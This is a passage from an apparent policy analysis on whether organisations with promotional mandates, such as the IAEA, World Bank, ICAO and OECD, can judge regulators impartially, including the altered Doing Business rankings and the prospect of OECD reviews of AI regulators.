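A government that fears a bad report can decline to ask for a review, so the countries with the weakest regulators may be missing from the record. EU countries have less choice, and are in the set partly because the EU requires peer reviews. Elsewhere, governments may invite a team because they are confident in their regulators. Accurate reviewers would then write mild reports, which an outsider could mistake for leniency. An outsider could just as easily conclude from these reports that regulators in general are sound, but the reports provide no evidence about regulators that were not reviewed.

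Expense and workload, as well as fear of criticism, can keep a regulator from inviting a review. The host pays the team's travel costs and prepares a long self-assessment. The NRC's staff asked several regulators that had hosted a second or later mission, and nearly all said it had taken at least as much work as the first. In the United States, the board representing the states that regulate radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC advised against taking part, because of the burden. A staff shortage may therefore lead a regulator to put off a review, even though the shortage is why it needs one.

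Timing matters most in countries that are new to nuclear power. The IAEA divides the introduction of nuclear power into three phases, ending with the construction of the first plant. It reports that some newcomers tend to invite an IRRS team only in that last phase. By then the government has usually committed money and political reputation to the project, so a recommendation to move the regulator out of a pro-nuclear ministry will be harder to accept than it would have been a few years earlier. The agency now offers newcomers an additional, earlier review mission. A promoter would have little reason to offer this unless it wanted projects to last as well as to be approved.

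Making reviews compulsory would not by itself close these gaps. The convention obliges its 98 parties to take part in its reviews, yet 11 did not attend the 2026 meeting, 13 submitted no national report and 33 asked no written questions. Only 12 had put their reports on the IAEA's website when the meeting began. Participants also noted that the groups of countries had used different methods to decide what deserved praise, despite having checklists meant to make them consistent.

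### The missing comparison

The best way to test whether the IAEA's promotional mandate softens its verdicts would be to have a reviewer without such a mandate examine the same regulators, at about the same time and against the same standard. If the mandate has this effect, the other reviewer should find more failures of independence, particularly in countries with ambitious nuclear plans. No such comparison appears to have been published.

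After Fukushima, European regulators carried out stress tests, which reassessed how plants would withstand extreme events, and then reviewed each other's results. The IAEA noted in 2013 that their peer review report did not explicitly deal with the regulatory framework. Other groups of regulators also made assessments outside the IRRS. Regulators from Latin America and Spain found no breach of the rules under which their plants were licensed and no weakness that required urgent action. A group of nine regulators, including those of Japan, France and the United States, noted that plants in its members' countries remained safe to operate. Regulators thus reached reassuring conclusions without an IAEA team, but they were judging plants in their own countries, and each had an interest in finding that its earlier supervision had been sound.

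National inquiries can also be compared with IRRS reviews. Japan's parliamentary commission was much harsher about NISA than the IRRS team had been, but the commission had the benefit of knowing about the accident. In India, the national auditor reported three years before the IRRS team came, and both found the regulator's legal footing inadequate. Two countries are too few to support a conclusion, but a researcher could collect reports by national auditors, courts and parliamentary committees on other regulators that IRRS teams have reviewed, and check whether the teams missed or softened problems already on the public record. Cases where the other body reported shortly before the team arrived would be most useful, because hindsight could not explain any difference between their findings.

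## What happened in other organisations that both promoted and judged

Other organisations besides the IAEA have had to combine judging with a conflicting task, and some have left better records. The best measurements are of national agencies in the United States.

### Scores for 144 US agencies

After the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima accident, politicians reorganised the regulators involved. In each case, critics blamed a regulator that had duties besides regulation. Carrigan (2012) tested whether such regulators generally perform worse in a Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*.

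Carrigan used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office rated almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Budget examiners worked with agency staff to grade each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results grade, which measured how far a programme had met its goals. He combined the grades of 1,062 programmes into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more money. He classed an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

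| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with mixed work scored 24 per cent below the pure regulators and 15 per cent below the agencies that did not regulate. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan (2017), the book that grew out of the dissertation, gives 32 and 17 per cent because it expresses the same gaps as percentages of the mixed agencies' score. The mixed agencies scored 9 points below the other 106 agencies as a group. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points both after Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leaning and when he compared agencies within the same government department.

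Within the 38 mixed agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. If officials were sacrificing regulation to promotion, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower, so the gap does not show that they were. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but the scores only measured whether programmes met their goals, and a regulator friendly to industry could score well by meeting undemanding ones.

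Confusion among staff explains a small part of the gap. In federal surveys, 29 per cent of employees in the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. When Carrigan allowed for this, the gap shrank by 14 per cent. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), reports that agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. The IAEA is in a similar position when it helps a government plan reactors and also reviews that government's regulator.

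The study has other limits. President George W. Bush's budget office produced the ratings, and agencies with more conservative leanings did better. A difference in leaning about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments went with a difference of 11 points in the ratings. That is more than the gap Carrigan was studying, although he adjusted for leaning. The study also counted almost any second task, and few of the 38 agencies had to expand an industry that they also regulated, so the 9 points measure the effect of mixed work in general rather than of promotion.

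### The US offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was in a position much closer to the IAEA's. It regulated offshore drilling, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and collected federal revenue from oil and gas on land and at sea. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Critics argued that an agency with an interest in production had good reason not to restrict it. The Interior Department's inspector general had also found that staff at one Louisiana office accepted lunches and sports tickets from drilling companies and went hunting and fishing with people from the industry.

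Carrigan thinks collecting revenue did little harm to safety at MMS. When the interior secretary, James Watt, created MMS in 1982, he gave revenue collection its own division because an earlier agency run by scientists had neglected it. The revenue and offshore divisions worked in different places, with different skills and computer systems. Their lack of contact mostly hurt revenue collection, since auditors struggled to get production data from the offshore staff.

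Critics also objected that Congress let MMS pay part of its costs from the rent on oil leases. Carrigan points out that this rent came only from leases that were not yet producing, so an official who wanted more rent would have delayed permits to drill. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

The leasing task is harder to dismiss. The staff who leased the seabed, estimated its resources and regulated drilling worked closely together in one division, and Carrigan accepts that this created the conditions for conflict. But he finds that leasing got more attention than safety mainly because of pressures outside the agency. From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents wanted more offshore oil. A 1995 law reduced what companies owed on oil from deep water, and a 2006 law required MMS to offer more than eight million acres for lease within a year. From 1996 to 2009, the budgets for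 leasing and for estimating resources each grew by 3.7 per cent a year, while the budget for regulation grew by 2.3 per cent. Public opinion moved in the same direction. In a 1991 Gallup poll, almost four times as many Americans put the environment before economic growth as put growth first, but by early 2010 slightly more chose growth.

On this account, a regulator with no other task would have faced pressure from the same politicians and might have behaved similarly. Carrigan's evidence is strong on where the pressure came from but weaker on whether the agency's structure made it harder to resist. He acknowledges that a separate regulator might have been better protected.

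Carrigan also explains why a government might deliberately give one agency conflicting tasks. Before 1982, one agency leased the seabed and another oversaw drilling, and they duplicated some work while neglecting the rest. In his formal model, a politician who wants both goals to succeed benefits from a single agency that can move staff between tasks as conditions change, but its officials may misjudge which goal the politician cares about more.

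### Three separations

The US government has responded to such conflicts by separating the tasks. Carrigan's scores cannot show whether this worked in the three best-known cases, because they began after the first two separations and ended before the third.

There is no common measure for comparing the performance of the Atomic Energy Commission, abolished in 1974, with that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over its safety work. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. This finding is a reason to doubt that a new agency quickly changes its outlook, especially when it inherits its predecessor's staff. The accident is weak evidence against the separation itself,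 because the older agency had approved the reactor's construction.

The change at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1996 is a closer parallel to removing promotion from the IAEA's Statute. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote civil aviation after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, but left the agency in place. A lower accident rate after 1996 would not show that the new wording helped, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. A better test would compare decisions that the FAA controls, such as how often it fined airlines or refused certificates, before and after the change. The FAA could still be too close to a manufacturer without the promotional duty. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised it for leaving too much of the aircraft's safety assessment to Boeing.

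The government broke up MMS in stages, beginning a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, when Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide its three tasks. A separate revenue office opened by October 2010, and a year later the department finished splitting the remaining work between a safety bureau and a leasing bureau. Oil spills are a poor measure of whether the breakup helped, because they had been at historically low levels until MMS's last year. Carrigan warns that where disasters are rare but extreme, serious problems can go unnoticed in years with few accidents. The same caution applies to any such years since 2011. Carrigan finished his dissertation in May 2012, so he was making a forecast when he wrote that the breakup would bring limited benefits and revive the old coordination problems.

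The separations of 1996 and 2010 also followed disasters. Safety is likely to look better after an exceptionally bad year even if nobody changes anything, and a regulator under public scrutiny will probably be stricter for a while, whatever its structure.

MMS was a regulator that decided who could drill and under what conditions, so any neglect of safety directly affected the rigs. The IAEA reviews regulators that make such decisions, and a lenient report does no direct harm if the regulator is sound. The reasons for combining promotion with oversight also differ. A regulator may need to coordinate leasing with inspection every week, whereas a reviewer mainly gains access and local knowledge from its other dealings with a government. Carrigan's 9-point gap therefore does not estimate how far a promotional mandate distorts the IAEA's reviews. International bodies that judge their own member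 states are a better comparison.

### The World Bank's ranking of business rules

The World Bank's annual report, *Doing Business*, ranked 190 economies on how easy their regulations made it to do business. It was meant to encourage governments to compete in simplifying their rules. The Bank also lent to many of these governments, sold advice to some of them and depended on its member states for capital.

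In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why staff had altered data in two editions. The changes affected four countries. The lawyers report that they collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*).

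| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, legal rights and taxes | Ranked 78th, as in the previous year, instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Legal rights score and time needed to comply with value added tax | Higher score, meant to put it ahead of Jordan as the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Time needed to comply with value added tax, because its system resembled the Saudi one | No change in overall rank |
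| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left out | Lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved countries |

China, the Bank's third-largest shareholder according to the Press Herald, complained about its ranking while the Bank was negotiating a capital increase. In October 2017, after managers had approved a final report that put China 85th, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the *Doing Business* team how adding Hong Kong's data would change China's rank. China would have risen to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution. Her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, then worked with managers who looked for data they could plausibly change without affecting other countries.

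One change concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so managers could justify giving China more credit for it. The director in charge later acknowledged to the lawyers that managers had made "judgment calls" to accommodate geopolitical considerations. He said Georgieva had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

The lawyers found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report, but the lawyers found the staff who contradicted him more credible. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*).

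Paid advice was a larger factor in the Saudi case. Saudi Arabia had bought several advisory contracts from the Bank, some on subjects the ranking measured. In January 2019 Djankov predicted in a speech there that the Bank's advice would bring significant gains in the ranking. Later that year, as director of the department that produced *Doing Business*, he told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place among the most improved countries. He told the lawyers that the idea came from two officials in the Bank's Middle East division, who denied it. Machen and colleagues thought it likely that the change was partly a reward for a valued client, and that a better score would also have made the advice look effective. *Doing Business* staff said that colleagues who advised governments had lobbied them for better scores, and most of the employees interviewed considered the arrangement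 a conflict of interest.

Azerbaijan is an exception to this pattern because its score went down. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the businesspeople and lawyers who supplied the data. He had three reforms left out even though the team's check had confirmed most of the data. He also introduced a new scoring method early, after learning that it would reduce Azerbaijan's score. A manager with this much discretion could lower a country's score out of personal distrust as easily as he could raise another's to please a client.

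Staff carried out changes they knew were improper. Many feared Djankov, who had said at a meeting that he would find out if anyone complained to the ethics office. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States. The team lacked written rules that an employee could cite when refusing an instruction. Staff reported their concerns to management only after Djankov had left the Bank.

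The motives the lawyers described mostly concerned the Bank's need for capital, its relations with clients and its wish to prove that its advice worked. The lawyers did not attribute any of the changes to a belief in business-friendly regulation. An international reviewer could therefore remove promotion from its founding text and still have most of the problems that ruined *Doing Business*.

The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021, saying that trust in its research was "vital" (quoted in The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review*). The lawyers had recommended written procedures, outside audits, public data, a ban on sharing rankings before they were final, and better protection for the team from senior management and advisory staff.

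The Bank published the first edition of a successor, Business Ready (B-READY), in October 2024, covering 50 economies. It scores a country's rules, its public services and how efficiently firms can deal with them in practice separately, and does not combine these scores into an overall rank. The Bank also publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores and find any that do not follow from the answers it collected. The data would be less useful for detecting a change like the one to China's legal rights score, where managers chose between expert opinions, unless outsiders could also read those opinions. These safeguards do not remove the motives to alter scores, since the Bank still needs its members' capital and sells advice to governments.

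### The aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, resembles the IAEA more closely than the World Bank does. Article 44 of its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, commits it to fostering the planning and development of international air transport. The article's first aim is the "safe and orderly growth" of civil aviation, which ties growth to safety more closely than the IAEA's Statute does. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well states oversee aviation safety.

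Auditors use a standard list of questions. There were 790 in the edition that they used from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. They mark each question as satisfactory or not satisfactory, leave out any that do not apply to the country, and calculate the score as follows:

Score (%) = (satisfactory questions / applicable questions) × 100

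A state that satisfied 500 of 750 applicable questions would score 66.7 per cent. The global average was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. Each question counts equally, so a missing procedure for amending regulations can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating a separate score from the questions that matter most for safety.

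ICAO auditors must record a deficiency if they cannot obtain sufficient evidence that a state complies, and the deficiency stays on the record until ICAO has verified the correction. The state therefore bears the burden of proof. A similar rule would have made it harder for the 2007 team in Tokyo to accept the Japanese government's account of its regulator's independence.

States also have less control over the timing and publication of an ICAO audit than over an IAEA review. ICAO schedules its visits according to risk, considering earlier results and air traffic volume. States can ask for a postponement, and ICAO granted ten between 2022 and 2024. It had audited 187 member states by the end of that period. Anyone can look up a country's scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

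ICAO's auditors are willing to lower a country's score. Among states audited more than once in the past decade, ICAO counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by about 21 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by about 15. An organisation that mainly wanted to please its members would be unlikely to lower so many scores.

ICAO's audits seem to test regulatory independence only lightly. They cover eight "critical elements" of safety oversight, which include laws, staff, inspections and the correction of faults. States must fund their regulators adequately and give the regulators' staff guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest. None of the elements requires a state to separate its aviation regulator from the bodies that promote or run air transport, though some audit questions may touch on this. A regulator inside a ministry that also owns the national airline could probably score well.

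ICAO gives more attention to the independence of accident investigators, who may have to criticise the regulator. It reports that only 44 per cent of states have set up an independent investigation authority. ICAO is therefore willing to say that most of its members fall short on a sensitive subject, at least in a global total that names no country.

ICAO has also claimed that its scores predict safety. According to an official report quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, the rate of effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". Independent tests of this claim are scarce. Even a sound correlation need not mean that the audits prevent accidents, because richer countries can afford both better regulators and newer aircraft. In its latest report, ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of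 1975 to 1999. ICAO credits the improvement to the audits, better technology and other measures, but does not estimate how much the audits contributed. Almost every state has now had an audit, so researchers have few unaudited states for comparison. They could instead check whether safety improved sooner in the countries ICAO audited first.

Aviation, unlike nuclear regulation, also has a second reviewer. The FAA assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards, and it has had no promotional duty since 1996. A researcher could compare its verdicts with ICAO's on the same countries. The FAA may also be biased, however, because a poor assessment stops a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States, where they compete with American carriers.

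### Trouble and restraint

The table compares the IAEA's reviews with the other two international examples.

| | IAEA reviews of regulators | *Doing Business* | ICAO audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a review takes place | The state | The World Bank | ICAO, according to risk |
| Who judges | Mostly regulators from other countries | World Bank staff | ICAO audit teams |
| Form of the verdict | Written findings | Score and rank | Percentage from standard questions |
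| Other dealings with the state | Technical help | Loans and paid advice | Help in correcting faults |
| Publication | After 90 days, unless the state objects | Yearly | Scores for each state online |

Paid services contributed to the problems at the World Bank, but they do not always cause problems. ICAO, for example, also carries out projects for governments at their expense. The Saudi contracts were dangerous because a better score would make the Bank's own advice look successful, and because the official directing the ranking had publicly predicted the improvement. The IAEA would face a similar problem if the staff who had helped a country set up its regulator also influenced the verdict on that regulator. Its use of foreign reviewers reduces this risk.

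Discretion over scores did the most damage, since it played a part in all four altered results. World Bank managers could reopen finished data and choose among defensible readings of a law. ICAO's auditors have less discretion because they work from fixed questions and must record a deficiency when evidence is missing. The IAEA's reviewers are in between, because a fixed rule sets the grade of a finding but the reviewers decide whether there has been a failure.

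Pressure from China, a large member, influenced the Bank without anyone having to threaten it. Kim's aides and Georgieva knew that China's support was important to the capital increase. Large members have similar influence at the IAEA, which depends on them for much of its budget. Even so, the 2015 recommendation to India shows that a member's importance does not always prevent criticism.

The IAEA and ICAO may also have better records because outsiders have seen little of their internal work. The Bank's staff had to alter numbers, which left evidence that investigators could trace years later. An IAEA reviewer could weaken a finding by choosing a milder word before anyone outside the team saw the draft.

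## Whether the OECD could judge the independence of AI regulators

The OECD is an obvious candidate to review AI regulators, because it already advises governments on AI and its members have reviewed one another's policies for decades. It also collects statistics, compares national policies and negotiates common standards. It had 38 member countries in 2025, most of them rich democracies. Its founding treaty, like the IAEA's, commits it to an economic aim.

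### A duty to pursue growth

Article 1 of the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) commits the OECD to promoting policies designed "to achieve the highest sustainable economic growth and employment", a rising standard of living and financial stability. The policies are also meant to support sound economic expansion, including in developing countries, and the growth of world trade.

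This duty is looser than the IAEA's. The treaty names no particular technology, so the OECD can conclude that a particular use of AI would harm an economy. In Article 2, members also agree to avoid developments that might endanger their own economies or those of other countries. To justify strict reviews of AI regulators, an official could argue that a serious AI accident would be such a development.

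The OECD's commitment to AI comes from a later text, the AI Principles, which ministers adopted in May 2019. The principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI and aim to "foster innovation and trust in AI" while respecting human rights and democratic values, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In June 2019, the G20 group of large economies based its own principles on them. By July 2021, 46 governments had adopted the OECD's principles, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to regulation by the law firm White & Case.

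The Principles describe what trustworthy AI should be like and make five recommendations to governments, on research, infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. They have no legal force, and none of the five recommendations calls for a regulator that is independent of AI developers. An OECD team that reviewed a regulator against the Principles would have no equivalent of the IAEA's requirement of effective independence.

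### The OECD's AI work in 2026

In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which governments had founded in 2020 to support practical projects on responsible AI. The combined partnership had 44 members at the time, including India and Brazil, which do not belong to the OECD.

The OECD's most direct contact with AI developers is through a reporting framework it launched in February 2025. The framework follows a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Companies volunteer to answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. A reviewer could compare a company's answers with what its national regulator knows. But the framework also gives the OECD a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since a company could stop answering if it resented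 an OECD report that criticized a regulator friendly to it.

Much of the OECD's other AI work aims to get more firms to use the technology. *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (OECD, 2025) reported that 40 per cent of large firms in member countries used AI, compared with 11.9 per cent of small ones, and proposed policies to raise adoption among smaller firms. A further survey of small firms, *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), found that adoption was rising rapidly, mostly through off-the-shelf products, although its sample was not representative. In *KI Forum*, a set of slides for a German audience, the OECD linked AI's economic gains to the speed of adoption and advised governments to build trust, clarify regulation and lower regulatory barriers for business.

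Because the OECD wants people to trust AI, it has the same mixed motives about exposing a weak regulator as the IAEA.

The OECD has probably come closest to examining AI oversight in its January 2026 paper on how financial supervisors deal with AI. *AI in the Financial Sector*, a summary on the legal blog PayTechLaw, reports that the OECD took a high-level view and assumed that member states generally had suitable regulatory frameworks already. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a paper about practical difficulties, but a team looking for regulatory capture would have to test it.

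### What the OECD told Germany

The *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* (2024) shows how the organisation reviews a government's AI policy. The three federal ministries that ran Germany's AI strategy, responsible for research, the economy and labour, were evaluating it and invited the OECD to compare Germany with other countries. OECD staff worked in two phases between November 2022 and October 2023, conducted more than 90 interviews and made four visits to Germany. After the first phase they presented preliminary results and recommendations to the ministries. The labour ministry also gave the OECD money for the review, and the federal government financed a research programme that supplied some of the data.

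Five chapters, on talent, business, regulation, society and the public sector, contain 30 recommendations between them. The table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, talent, funding and wider use of AI | 15 | Better tax incentives for small firms that take up AI |
| Rules, guidance and training | 5 | A central team to help the German states run regulatory experiments |
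| Strategy and coordination | 4 | A body in the Federal Chancellery to oversee the AI strategy |
| Public involvement | 3 | A citizens' assembly on AI |
| Safeguards against harm | 3 | Impact assessments and audits of algorithms used by government |

Half of the recommendations therefore concern growth and adoption, and a tenth concern safeguards. Some could be classified differently, and counting all five on rules, guidance and training as safeguards would raise that share to about a quarter. The three clearest safeguards are the audits and impact assessments, a public register of AI systems used by government, and policies for the trustworthy use of AI at work. All three apply to organisations that use AI, not to the companies that develop it or the authority that would supervise those companies.

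The chapter on regulation does use the word "oversight", but for a body that would oversee and coordinate the AI strategy. The OECD recommended placing this body at the highest political level to make the ministries carry out the strategy. This is sensible for a programme that several ministries run, but the same position would be a weakness in a safety regulator, because the head of government could more easily influence its decisions. The chapter also mentions a centre that Germany had planned but not yet formally launched, which would assess the AI systems of police and security agencies. None of the chapter's six recommendations deals with that delay, and the chapter does not assess whether any regulator is independent of AI developers.

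The OECD did criticise Germany's handling of one kind of regulation. In its key findings, it said that a "cautious interpretation of data protection legislation" limited the data available for AI, and it wanted data protection authorities to draw up protocols for sharing personal data. In healthcare, it criticised strict adherence to the law and an overly cautious attitude to innovation. These criticisms may be justified, since unclear rules can stop useful research without protecting anyone. However, the OECD treated regulators' caution as a problem and did not consider whether any regulator was too lenient.

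Timing partly excuses the missing assessment, because Germany had not yet chosen a supervisor under the EU's AI Act when the OECD did its interviews. *The AI Act in Germany* (2026), from the Berlin research institute IEP, describes a plan to give the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, while the financial regulator keeps responsibility for AI in finance. The Federal Network Agency belongs to the portfolio of the economy ministry, one of the three ministries running the AI strategy in 2024. The OECD could not have judged the agency's conduct as an AI supervisor, but it could have advised Germany to keep any future supervisor apart from ministries that promote AI.

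The labour ministry's funding did not prevent criticism. OECD staff reported that the people they interviewed saw no strategic vision or leadership in German AI policy. They estimated public investment in AI at €6 per person a year, compared with €6.6 in France and €6.5 in Britain. They also noted that the government had given the fullest account of its own AI use in response to questions from the opposition in parliament. But a ministry could accept most of this criticism, since officials who want a larger budget have little reason to object to being told that their budget is small.

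The same applies to adoption. The OECD reported that 12 per cent of German firms used AI in 2023, above the EU average of 8 per cent, yet its key findings list "only modest adoption" among the country's weaknesses. This is mild criticism, because the government already intends to increase adoption, and it reveals little about how the OECD would treat a subject the government did not welcome.

The host could also use the review for publicity. *OECD Deems Germany “Global Leader” in Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Germany's trade and investment agency on Presseportal, presented the country as a world-class environment for AI. The OECD had made the narrower claim that Germany's strategy laid the foundation for it to become a global leader in AI research. A government with a favourable review of its AI regulator would probably quote it in the same way.

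Germany is only one country, and the OECD has reviewed others, including Egypt. In 2024 it also surveyed all EU member states on how far they had carried out the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI and wrote a note on each. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan is meant to promote AI development, investment and cooperation. In both exercises the questions came from a largely promotional programme, so the small share of advice about oversight may reflect what governments asked for more than what the OECD believes. An organisation that advises a client on AI adoption could still answer honestly if asked about regulatory capture.

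### Advice on independent regulators

The OECD has better credentials on regulators in general than on AI regulators. In 2012 its Council recommended that governments organise regulatory agencies so that they decide impartially, without conflicts of interest or improper influence. In 2014 the OECD published principles advising against giving a regulator conflicting functions unless combining them clearly benefits the public and the government can manage the conflict. Its 2017 guidance covers a regulator's daily independence, including who appoints its leaders, where its money comes from and how its staff deal with industry. An OECD team could use these documents to assess an AI regulator without waiting for governments to agree a new standard.

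The OECD has also applied its advice to individual regulators that asked for an assessment, including Ireland's utilities regulator, Peru's energy and mining regulator and Brazil's electricity regulator. Officials from other countries' regulators work on these assessments with OECD staff, so the method resembles that of an IAEA mission.

Most of the regulators the OECD has assessed so far control prices and access in industries such as electricity and telecommunications. Investors in those industries fear that politicians will force prices down once a company has built its network, so a regulator independent of ministers attracts investment. The OECD can recommend that kind of independence without compromising its mandate to promote growth. Independence from the regulated companies may be harder to defend on the same grounds, especially if the companies say that strict rules will drive them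 abroad. The OECD's guidance covers both kinds, but its record with utilities is stronger evidence that it will defend regulators against politicians than that it will expose regulators who favour industry.

A favourable OECD assessment cannot protect a regulator. The OECD assessed Mexico's energy regulators in 2017, and in 2025 Mexico abolished two of them and moved much of their work closer to the energy ministry.

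### The bribery reviews and the BAE case

The best evidence that the OECD can criticise a powerful member is its work on bribery. The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention requires governments to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. Article 5 forbids them to let national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspects influence an investigation or prosecution. This is close to a test of prosecutors' effective independence.

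The countries that have joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention monitor one another through the Working Group on Bribery. Two of them supply examiners for each review, and OECD staff assist. The examiners study the reviewed country's laws and cases, then visit to question officials, prosecutors, companies, lawyers and journalists. The whole group discusses the draft, then adopts the final report and its recommendations. The country under review can argue against a finding but cannot block it. The group publishes the report, and the country must later explain what it has done in response.

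The group's hardest test came from the United Kingdom. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped its inquiry into payments connected with military aircraft that BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, had sold to Saudi Arabia. Ministers said that continuing would endanger national security because Saudi Arabia might stop cooperating against terrorism. Critics suspected that the government also wanted to protect future arms sales.

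Within weeks the Working Group publicly expressed serious concern about whether the decision was compatible with the convention. It then ordered a review of the United Kingdom outside the normal cycle. In July 2008 Britain's highest court ruled that the head of the Serious Fraud Office had acted lawfully. The group still published a severe report that October, condemning Britain's long failure to replace its outdated bribery laws and warning that trading partners might start checking British companies more carefully.

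The report did not revive the inquiry. Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010, but the group deserves only part of the credit, because British law reformers had also been pressing for change and the BAE affair had embarrassed the government at home. The episode is still good evidence of the reviewers' independence, because a committee of an organisation devoted to economic growth criticised one of its largest members over a case involving a major exporter, even after a national court had accepted the government's position.

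Several features of the system made this possible. Britain had accepted a binding treaty, so the group had a clear rule to judge it by. Reviews follow a schedule that no country controls, and the group could add one when something went wrong. Britain had no veto, so its delegation could not demand weaker conclusions in exchange for its consent. Because of the rule on publication, British ministers could not keep the report from voters or foreign companies. An IAEA team lacks the last three advantages or has them to a lesser degree.

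Commercial rivalry helped as well. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, and American companies complained for years that competitors elsewhere could still pay bribes, so the US government wanted other countries to enforce similar laws. In the bribery group, exporters from the examiners' own countries gain when a foreign regulator becomes stricter, which makes the examiners a little like the opposing advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

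Whether governments' interests would align on AI as they did on bribery depends on how they think strict regulation affects their companies. A government whose developers must pay for safety testing would want other countries to require it too. One that sees light regulation as a competitive advantage in AI would rather have no reviews, and might prefer its rivals' regulators to be strict while its own stayed lenient. The bribery group worked because its members had already agreed that nobody should gain from bribery, but they have not agreed on how much AI regulation is too little.

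### What the OECD shares with the IAEA

The table compares the IAEA's reviews with the OECD's two approaches.

| | IAEA reviews of regulators | OECD review of Germany's AI policy | OECD bribery reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | The state | Three ministries | The group, on a fixed schedule |
| Yardstick | Safety standards, including effective independence | The AI Principles and Germany's own strategy | A binding convention |
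| Who judges | Mostly regulators from other countries | OECD staff | Examiners from two countries, then the whole group |
| Host's influence on the text | Comments on the draft | Ministries saw preliminary results | Comments, but no veto |

The German review is more exposed to pressure than an IAEA mission, because the body under review helped pay for it and the reviewers were staff of an organisation that promotes AI adoption. The bribery reviews are less exposed. Each of the three takes place under a parent organisation with an economic mission, so Article 1 alone cannot explain why the two OECD examples differ. The procedure and the subject matter probably explain more of the difference.

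Funding is one of the easier problems to solve. Under Article 20 of the OECD convention, members share the general expenses according to an agreed scale, while the Council decides how to finance other spending. This allows voluntary contributions like the German labour ministry's. The Council could require that reviews of AI regulators be funded only from the shared budget. That would end payments by the host, though large contributors would still influence the overall budget.

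Article 11 gives staff some protection by forbidding them to seek or take instructions from any government. The World Bank's staff had a similar protection, but its managers still altered data to suit China and Saudi Arabia. The head of the OECD, like the head of the IAEA, appoints the staff who promote the technology, and would also appoint those who support the reviews.

An association of national employers' and industry federations has formally advised the OECD since 1962, as has a trade union committee, and people from technology companies sat on the expert group that prepared its AI Principles. Reviewers should hear from companies, which know how their own systems work. But if reviewers also consult them on the standard for judging independence, the companies a regulator oversees could help to define what counts as proper independence from them. Reviewers could limit this risk by taking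 evidence from companies in the open and keeping them out of the discussions of the draft.

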